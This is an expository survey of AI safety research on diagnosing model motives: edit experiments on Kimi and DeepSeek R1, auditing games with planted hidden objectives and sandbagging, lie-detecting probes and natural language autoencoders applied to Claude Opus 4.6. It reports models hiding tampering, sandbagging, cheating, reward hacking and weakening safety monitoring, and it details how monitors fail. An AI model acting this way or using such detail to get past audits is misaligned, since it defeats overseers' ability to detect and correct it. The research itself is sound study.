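The *warning shot* post describes two uses for edits. Early in an investigation, they show which features of the situation affect the behaviour, and later they test specific predictions of a hypothesis. The post treats a successful prediction as substantial evidence, but advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly designed. This is reasonable for a single test, but an investigator who always follows the advice will find it hard to give up a favourite hypothesis.

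### The funding email

Aditya and Gerson used these steps on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's task was to improve an email asking investors to fund a drone company in Myanmar. Among the company's documents, it found a legal review revealing that the main client was a government agency that used the product to surveil the Rohingya, an ethnic minority. Kimi added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs and refused the task in fewer than 10%. In the remaining runs, it improved the email without mentioning the problem.

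The researchers first checked that the surveillance prompted the warnings. When they replaced it with mundane content, Kimi never added a warning. They also checked for evaluation awareness. Kimi sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, but it behaved almost identically in those runs, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

Kimi's reasoning contained many possible motives, including human rights, securities law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation. It also included a remark that people rarely reviewed the logs of this automated workflow. Aditya and Gerson treat this last point as an enabling factor, which makes the model more willing to act on a concern it already has. They then edited the situation to test each possible cause.

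| Change to the situation | Runs in which Kimi reported the surveillance |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Sentence about the unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Legal review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Legal review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Prompt states that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
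| Prompt states that disclosure would probably destroy the company | 57% |
| Company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change. Aditya and Gerson describe this effect as roughly three times as large as any other, but removing the sentence about the workflow lowered the rate by 14 points, nearly half as much as removing the ethical content did. Kimi doesn't seem to have been protecting the company, because it reported almost as often when disclosure would seriously damage the company.

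The effect of one edit can be a poor measure of a cause's strength when several causes are present. Suppose that each reason has its own independent chance of making Kimi report, and that one reason is enough. If the chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

P(report) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Without the ethical content, the remaining reasons produce a report in 35% of runs. Let p be the probability that the ethical content alone would lead to a report. For the total to be 65%, 1 − (1 − p) × 0.65 must equal 0.65, so on these assumptions p is about 0.46. Removing the ethical content lowers the rate by only 30 points because Kimi would have made some of those reports anyway.

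The edit to the company's location shows the same thing. In the original situation, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. The researchers then removed the ethical and legal triggers, along with a line saying that investor materials had described the client vaguely as a regional security service. After that, the move to Sweden lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. If the formula is right, these last two rates imply that the location has a chance of about 0.16, which predicts a fall to about 58% in the original situation, close to the measured 59%. The location could therefore have had the same strength in both tests, even though it looked trivial in the first.

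But the formula fails in a third test. With the line about the vague description present and the other triggers removed, the move to Sweden lowered the rate from 18% to 13%, while the formula predicts about 2%. The line and the location seem to have partly substituted for each other, so removing either did little while the other remained. Aditya and Gerson call this an interaction between causes, and an investigator who edited one feature at a time would miss it.

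### What Kimi said about its motives

Aditya and Gerson also required Kimi to justify each change to the email. In runs where it reported the surveillance, nearly all the justifications mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law. Fewer (84%) mentioned ethical concerns, even though removing the ethical content changed its behaviour the most. Ranking Kimi's motives by how often it mentioned them would therefore have put the strongest one below two weaker ones.

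Kimi's justifications were still somewhat informative, because they changed with the situation. When the product monitored vehicles instead of people, mentions of human rights disappeared and mentions of ethics fell from 84% to 26%. But how often Kimi gave a reason was a poor guide to how much that reason mattered.

Kimi did better when the researchers asked it to rank five candidate motives. It most often put human rights first and legal compliance second, with investor protection further down. Ranking forces the model to choose among respectable reasons that it could list together in a justification. But the researchers supplied the candidates, so Kimi couldn't name a motive they hadn't thought of.

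The researchers got the same order when they showed Kimi a transcript and asked which motives would matter most, without having it carry out the task. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the job applicant, in which outsiders guessed the influences on a judgement about as well as the people who had made it. Kimi's ranking was correct as far as the edits can show, but Kimi may have inferred it from the transcript, with no special access to its own motives. Its predictions of its own conduct were also slightly unreliable. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a run and asked what it would do, it said it would report in 78% of cases, but it reported in 65% when doing the task.

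The researchers then changed who would receive the email. Kimi reported the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% of those to new investors and 56% of those to a company considering a takeover. The rate was only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If Kimi had only wanted to expose the abuse, it should have told the reporter and the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that it wanted to protect people who were about to make a financial decision without the facts. They asked Kimi about its reasons after 70 runs, and every time it chose this explanation over the alternative that investors could hold the company to account.

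But changing the recipient also changes what sort of email it is. An employee who found a problem in an internal legal review would normally raise it with the board rather than a landlord. Kimi may have been following ordinary office conventions about who should hear of such problems, and the unanimous answer to a question with two main options does little to rule this out.

### DeepSeek R1 and its supposed earlier self

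In a different environment, the researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 an easy maths test and asked it to report anything suspicious. The files included a note in which a supposed earlier instance of R1 wrote that it had deliberately made the questions too easy, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 denied having seen anything suspicious.

R1's chain of thought suggested a less obvious explanation than an objection to the weapons, and one the researchers hadn't expected. R1 often weighed honesty against harm for several paragraphs, then settled the matter by writing that it was the same model as the earlier instance and ought to act consistently with it. The researchers therefore changed the note's story so that a whistleblowing employee had tampered with the test, and left the reason about weapons as it was. R1's rate of denial fell to 7.4%. The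 same change at most halved the rate in the other models they tested.

R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which is evidence against the explanation that it simply trusted a note from itself more than one from an employee. The researchers also reran the reasoning and rejected every sentence about the earlier instance's identity. This lowered the rate of denial from 46.9% to 33.0%, about a third of the fall they got by changing who had tampered with the test. The sentences therefore seem to have contributed to the behaviour, but much of the effect may have come through other parts of the reasoning or without appearing in it.

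The motive also depended on the details of the note. R1 denied the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier instance had done it for fun, so consistency alone wasn't enough. The rate also fell sharply when the researchers removed a closing line in which the earlier instance hoped that the reader would understand. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that it isn't clear what "self-consistency" means here. Even so, the result is useful for investigating preparation. An agent that finds spare credentials apparently left by an earlier instance might keep them because it takes them as a precedent, a motive distinct from both task anticipation and power-seeking.

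### How edits can mislead

An edit may fail to change what the investigator meant to change. Aditya and Gerson studied a maths test whose documentation said that a model scoring above 50% would have abilities removed through unlearning and would not be deployed. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it often thought the user wanted a low score, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. When the researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, R1 still did badly in 34.9% of runs. It had noticed the sentence but found reasons to discount it. The rate fell to 4.2% only after they rewrote the documentation more thoroughly.

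A researcher who stopped after the first edit might have concluded that R1 was protecting itself. This may partly explain why Palisade and Google DeepMind got different results from instructions that both considered clear. But researchers who keep rewriting a prompt until the behaviour stops will probably find a wording that works, whatever the motive was. They can use that wording to prevent the behaviour, but it supports the confusion hypothesis only if the model's reasoning also shows that the earlier wording confused it.

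An edit may also introduce a new cause. Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that took shortcuts in the coding job, had to find a secret number by asking questions that often got wrong answers. It cheated in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, the rate fell to 56.5%. But Kimi also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point fall may therefore understate how much the prospect of a bad grade had mattered.

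Strong causes can hide weaker ones, as in the Myanmar case, and this also limits what Google DeepMind's replacement test can show. Gemini complied even when it faced being wiped, but it had just received an instruction that put shutdown above everything else, which would hide a weak preference for survival. Palisade's warning raised resistance when the instructions left more room for other influences. Both results fit models with a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction could override, although Palisade's result also fits a model that cared only about finishing its task.

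Follow-up questions also have limits. After runs in which Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated in the number task, the researchers asked it whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they showed it the same kind of run as an outside observer, it never said yes. Aditya and Gerson suspect that it had rationalized the cheating while doing the task. The observer's answers show that the model could recognize cheating, but not that it did so during the task, which we would need to know to tell misalignment from a mistake.

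All these investigations used artificial environments that the researchers could rerun as often as they liked. To rerun a real incident, they would need the full transcript, a copy of the files and a substitute for any outside services the agent had used. However, Anthropic has since edited transcripts from a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 released a malicious software package. The method also depends on a readable chain of thought to suggest motives that investigators can test. Aditya and Gerson would probably not have thought of self-consistency if R1 hadn't written about it.

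According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" in October 2026 for why some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring. The article says OpenAI planned to look for one using paired evaluations, resampling from the same point, and probes of the models' activations.

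## A planted hidden objective and the teams that searched for it

Researchers can test an interpretability audit by planting the answer in advance, much as they did when they used hints to test stated reasons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and had teams of people search for it.

The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the trainers didn't intend. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026), the researchers also used adversarial training to make the model conceal this objective, looking for prompts that made it confess and then training it to respond differently. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

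This result doesn't show that audits work three times out of four, because all the teams examined the same model and one telling clue could have helped several of them. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly report one. People who have learned the answer can't play again, which is one reason Anthropic later had an AI agent play the game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent won 42% of the time.

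### Two ways to read an activation

The simplest audit tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. For an activation with entries a₁ to aₙ,

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

If the activation is (2, −1, 3), the weights are (0.5, 1, 1) and b is −2, the score is 1. Real activations have thousands of entries. Researchers find the weights by collecting activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and adjusting the weights until the two groups get different scores. They then choose a threshold and treat any score above it as an alarm.

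In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a probe this way at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. Such a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may be dishonesty or something that happens to accompany it in those examples.

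A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, which researchers then try to interpret. In its basic form, it has an encoder, which turns the activation a into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

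loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the feature strengths, more heavily when λ is larger. The list usually has many more features than the activation has entries, but the penalty pushes most of them to zero for any given piece of text. That might leave five or fifty active features instead of thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually.

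The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers or a language model look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a description. The description an auditor reads, such as "access to servers", is a summary of those passages.

Even a short list of features can be too long to investigate, so Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked features by

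score = (average strength in the chosen text) × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active overall. A feature that is active half the time has its strength multiplied by about 0.7, and one that is active once in a thousand times by about 6.9. This removes features that are active everywhere, but it could mislead someone auditing the agent with the thirty machines. A feature for server access is rare in general conversation and would be active all through an ordinary computing job. It would rank high even if the agent was innocent, unless the auditor measured d on other computing jobs.

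### From a feature to a guess about an aim

To measure how much tools like these help, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included constant flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half of the models learned their behaviour from thousands of sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. The researchers also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one more effective than the other.

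The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

One model had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation and had the weaker training against confessing. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. A model that admired regulation might activate the same features, so the auditor could learn the topic from them but not the model's position. It found the position by asking about AI policy until the model showed a consistent bias. Anthropic's earlier auditing agent similarly used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis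 that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked it.

The sparse autoencoder wasn't the best tool even in this case. The auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a second model that takes questions about activations and answers in words. The oracle resembles Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. The auditor succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling, which needs no access to activations. It writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

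Across all 56 models, the three most successful tools worked entirely through text. For each tool, a helper model wrote varied prompts.

| What the auditor could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
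| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the top three tools were no better than chat, partly because the auditor used them badly. It didn't try raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

Tools that read or change activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the auditor slightly less successful than chat alone. Sometimes the auditor missed a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded with general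 questions about puzzles and coding.

The text-based tools seem to have worked largely by recovering material the models were trained on. Raw text was most successful on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% on the easiest ones. The idea of having the model write the user's messages came from the 2025 game, whose researchers suspected that a model learns to keep a secret only when speaking as the assistant. This method exposed a model that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but gave other people balanced feedback. When asked to write as a user, the model invented people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how it treated staff from different companies. None of the tools that used activations helped with this behaviour.

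Cywiński and colleagues got a similar result with models they trained to use a secret but deny knowing it. Prefilling was among the best methods for every kind of secret, while sparse autoencoders helped less. Their auditor had a large advantage over anyone investigating a real incident, because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. When the model secretly knew the user's gender, the auditor only had to choose between two answers.

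These methods may be much less useful for an aim that nobody planted. Developers don't give an agent 40,000 documents describing its tendency to hoard machines, so it would have no such text to reproduce. Questioning might still work if the aim shows up in ordinary conversation, as flattery did in AuditBench.

Two of the tools also led the auditor to look for motives that weren't there. When Sheshadri and colleagues changed activations to make models more honest, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. The other tool provided summaries of test conversations from a standard set of scenarios, many involving opportunities for sabotage. An auditor that had read these summaries often tested the model for self-preservation, while an auditor relying on chat almost never considered it. AuditBench doesn't directly penalize such mistakes,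 because an auditor can make nine false accusations and still succeed with the tenth guess.

### A game with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute's game, which Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, did penalize false accusations. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three did not. The team gave two of those three odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes.

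The second team classified one model correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three models that were not sandbagging, and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. The team probably overstated its confidence because the rules required high confidence to win.

Expectations caused some of these errors. One innocent model, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected a large model to do better, so it was suspicious when Yew made ordinary mistakes, such as repeating commands that had already failed. When another innocent model, Baobab, scored 49.9% on hard science questions, an AI agent that read transcripts for the team suggested that Baobab might have chosen a score near 50% to maintain "plausible deniability".

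The probes did better than the transcripts, although the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they raised false alarms when Baobab used double negatives or repeated the options in a multiple-choice question. They also wrongly raised suspicion of the third innocent model, Maple, because the team's comparison set of ordinary conversations was too narrow. They failed on the other sandbagger, Oak. In tic-tac-toe, they tended to give Cedar higher deception scores when it played correctly than when it blundered on purpose.

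In a second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem, then checked whether the model's score on that test jumped. Cedar's score rose so much that the team correctly identified it, and the team also stopped accusing Maple. But Baobab's score on the science questions rose by 10 percentage points, so it remained a suspect. The team also dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, and finished with two of the five models right. It ran out of time to try the method on Yew, or on the one test where Oak underperformed. Later analysis suggested that with those checks, it would probably have got both models right.

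After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models and found some suspicious features, including ones for hedging and refusal. They then looked at the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging. Its most active feature on the tests was described as "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model hadn't refused anything. This feature wasn't among the top 20 in ordinary conversations. An auditor who saw it in a model under suspicion might well have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

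Anthropic had more success in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent found all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two that weren't. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result applies to open sabotage.

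### Probes that look for lies

Probes can be tested on many more examples, because researchers can make a model lie as often as they like. One influential study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while falsely flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If 5% of a model's answers were deceptive, about 79% of flagged answers would still be deceptive, compared with 83% before the correction. The correction matters more for answers the probe doesn't flag, where the chance of deception rises from about 0.2% to 1.4%.

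Cooney and colleagues then compared four lie detectors on two kinds of lying. For the first, they instructed 31 open models to lie, and all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. For the second, they trained 13 models to deny a hidden behaviour or belief. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Two detectors were probes, and a third used the probabilities a model gave to its answers to follow-up questions. Typical scores for these three were 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones.

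The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. However, Cooney and colleagues had built the models to reveal their hidden beliefs in their chains of thought, because they needed proof that the models held those beliefs. This gave the detector an advantage it might not have with a real agent.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on agents that use tools, which are closer to the agent with the rented machines. For runs in which the agent falsified something, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen guilty example had a 97.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. But with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the guilty runs, and when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, it caught 18.9%.

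The false alarm rate also applies to single turns, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a long job. If an innocent agent takes 50 turns and each has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An investigator would need a rule for combining results across turns, and would have to measure that rule's false alarm rate on whole runs.

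The probe's result is also not evidence about the agent's internal state, because the runs came from Google's Gemini but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that processed the recorded runs. The probe could detect only what another model could pick up from the record. That can be useful for monitoring, but it gives no access to whatever made Gemini act.

Different kinds of deception also don't seem to share a single signal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved results only slightly, while matching a probe to each kind improved them about three times as much. But an investigator who doesn't yet know what an agent is doing, or whether it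 is deceiving anyone, can't easily choose the right probe.

### From planted aims to natural ones

A planted aim gives researchers a known right answer only if they planted the aim they intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that many deceptive models have anything like a deceptive aim. They compare a dog that whines at the door with a poker player who bluffs. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, even if its owner thinks it needs the toilet. The poker player bluffs to give the opponent a false belief. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog.

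Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of real beliefs in seven existing families of planted models and found little. In their own models, they checked whether a belief affected tasks beyond the ones used in training. One model had learned to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. That is better evidence of a belief than a trained denial. But this check is itself a way of detecting lies, so it excludes any model that never reveals its belief, and detectors are never tested on such models.

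Smith and colleagues raise another problem for audits of natural aims. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can learn to expect them. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it can find each one through a fresh search of the possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are very likely to work in exactly this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a single internal cause. An agent might keep its machines after every job, for a different small reason each time. This would be a real problem for the research group, but an auditor looking for a feature that represented lasting control might find nothing.

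Planting a behaviour may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations, and they warn that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit. Taylor and colleagues point out that planting can also make detection harder. Their sandbagging models had learned directly when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that came to underperform for its own reasons might have to work this out in its chain of thought, where a reader could see it. So it isn't safe to treat error rates from models with planted behaviours as either a best case or a worst case.

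The main argument for planted models is that nothing else can supply those error rates. A collection of suspicious incidents can't, because the motive in each one is in dispute. Smith and colleagues accept that planted models are valuable, but think researchers still need to establish what a model believes and wants. They are more hopeful about studying agents in complex settings, where an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

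Researchers also have to establish that a model is innocent apart from any fault they planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their base model may have had problems before they planted anything, so an auditor could find a real fault and get no credit for it. Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to show that a model had lost an ability instead of hiding it. They therefore allowed an innocent model's scores to fall by at most five percentage points during its preparation.

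The tests so far are too small to show reliably how often audits catch saboteurs or accuse innocent models. Anthropic's auditors caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would do the same about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The auditors accused neither of the two innocent models, but an audit with a 78% false alarm rate would also pass that test about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would need an audit to clear 59 innocent models without a mistake, or 299 for a rate below 1%. The models would also need to be trained in different ways, since AuditBench's average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

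The choice of innocent models matters as much as their number. To test an audit for power-seeking, researchers could train one group of agents to reserve spare machines and keep them after the job, and another to reserve just as many but give them back. Concepts such as access and control would be active in both groups while they prepared. If the researchers compared the first group only with agents that never reserved spares, a probe could score perfectly by detecting preparation, and it would then wrongly flag every careful agent in the second group.

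## Inspections of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release

In early 2026, Anthropic inspected the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. Nobody had planted an aim in either model, so the investigators had no known answer to check their findings against. They also relied heavily on a new tool.

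### From an activation to words and back

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but it uses English text instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in its prompt in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, produces a new activation from that description alone.

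Unmodified copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never met an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with practice material. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many passages of text, the verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The researchers then train the pair together on activations without summaries. They adjust the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make a close match possible. They score the match by

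fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The practice summaries alone bring the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Good matches and false descriptions

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, so the two models could develop a private code in which "carrot" meant something unrelated to carrots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

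A verbalizer could also help the reconstructor by copying the text the model was reading. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a version of the NLA that receives twelve neighbouring activations together. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text scored 0.64. That experiment used a small open model, so the number doesn't transfer directly to Claude, but it shows that a respectable score doesn't require any insight into what a model is thinking.

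*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good match shows only that the description identifies the activation. A fingerprint similarly identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the researcher Chalnev's test of a similar tool. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

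The practice summaries are another possible source of error. Opus 4.5 wrote them under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage. The verbalizer therefore learned to write like someone speculating about a model's thoughts before it received any reward for accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

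To measure confabulation, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in each description against that text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, and claims about specific details were right 24% of the time. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

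The researchers found two signs that a claim in a description is true. Deleting a true claim damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers look for recurring themes and give little weight to details. But they could check only claims about the text, because a claim that the model suspects a trap, for example, can't be checked against any passage.

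Editing a description gives better evidence, because it can show whether the model uses what the description mentions. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Odd answers became much more common. The description evidently captured something that influenced the choice, though the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

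Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a model with the same kind of planted objective as in the 2025 auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with no access to the training data found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. This worked with an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint. One that read a layer two thirds of the way through revealed individual habits but not the idea that connected them. The Opus 4.6 NLA also reads a layer two thirds of the way through, so it could miss such an objective.

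### The suspicion that Opus 4.6 didn't mention

One of Anthropic's staged tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In a run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, Opus 4.6 declined and gave an ethical reason, and its reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", and another referred to the scene as a safety evaluation.

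The researchers then looked for signs that the model suspected a test in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, produced a description for each token, and had a second model judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, at least one description did in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation. The rate of unspoken suspicion was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

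The method counts a transcript if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even a small error rate can affect the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with no suspicion in them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. A rate slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence of suspicion, but a rate of 26% is hard to explain by such errors alone.

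On the blackmail evaluation, the method also detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this happened because the model voiced its suspicion in a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so 50 random samples could easily miss it. But they also found that even tokens right next to the stated suspicion produced descriptions that left it out. A description that doesn't mention suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

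The researchers could not observe the model's belief directly, so they changed things that should affect it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on every one. This result is consistent with the NLA detecting what the model believes, but also with it recognizing text that resembles a benchmark, because the rewriting removed that resemblance. The researchers also changed the model's activations by adding a pattern associated with being tested, and measured suspicion rose on all six evaluations they tried. This shows that the NLA can detect the pattern when it is added, but not that the pattern is a belief when it occurs naturally.

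They preferred the NLA to asking Opus 4.6 whether it thought it was in a test, because a model answering a follow-up question can reread the whole transcript and notice clues it missed while acting, and because it might lie.

A model that doesn't mention suspecting a test may not be hiding the suspicion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi predicts that later versions will recognize tests more often and say so less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because the recognition will become instinctive.

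### Did the suspicion cause the refusal?

Opus 4.6 may have refused to blackmail Kyle for the reason it gave, and noticed that the scene looked artificial without that affecting its decision. It may also have refused because it thought someone was testing it, and offered an ethical reason because a good answer to such a test would contain one. Or it may have had both reasons, either of which would have been enough, like the overlapping reasons behind Kimi's warnings to investors. The NLA can't distinguish between these possibilities because it describes what the activation contains, not how that content affected the model's behavior.

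To test whether a model refuses only because it suspects a test, researchers have to remove the suspicion and check whether it still refuses. Anthropic tried this for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the report it publishes with each model. Its researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about testing and on matched prompts about something else, then subtracted that difference while the model worked. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but its rate of blackmail stayed near zero. The same was true of two related evaluations, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

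This result favours the ethical explanation, but less strongly than it seems to. The researchers also checked for unspoken suspicion with an activation oracle (Anthropic's name at the time for its verbalizer) and found that suspicion had fallen substantially but remained fairly common. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model would blackmail in 1% of situations it believed were real and never when it suspected a test. If the intervention reduced the share of runs in which it suspected a test from 90% to 60%, the blackmail rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. Detecting that increase would take thousands of runs.

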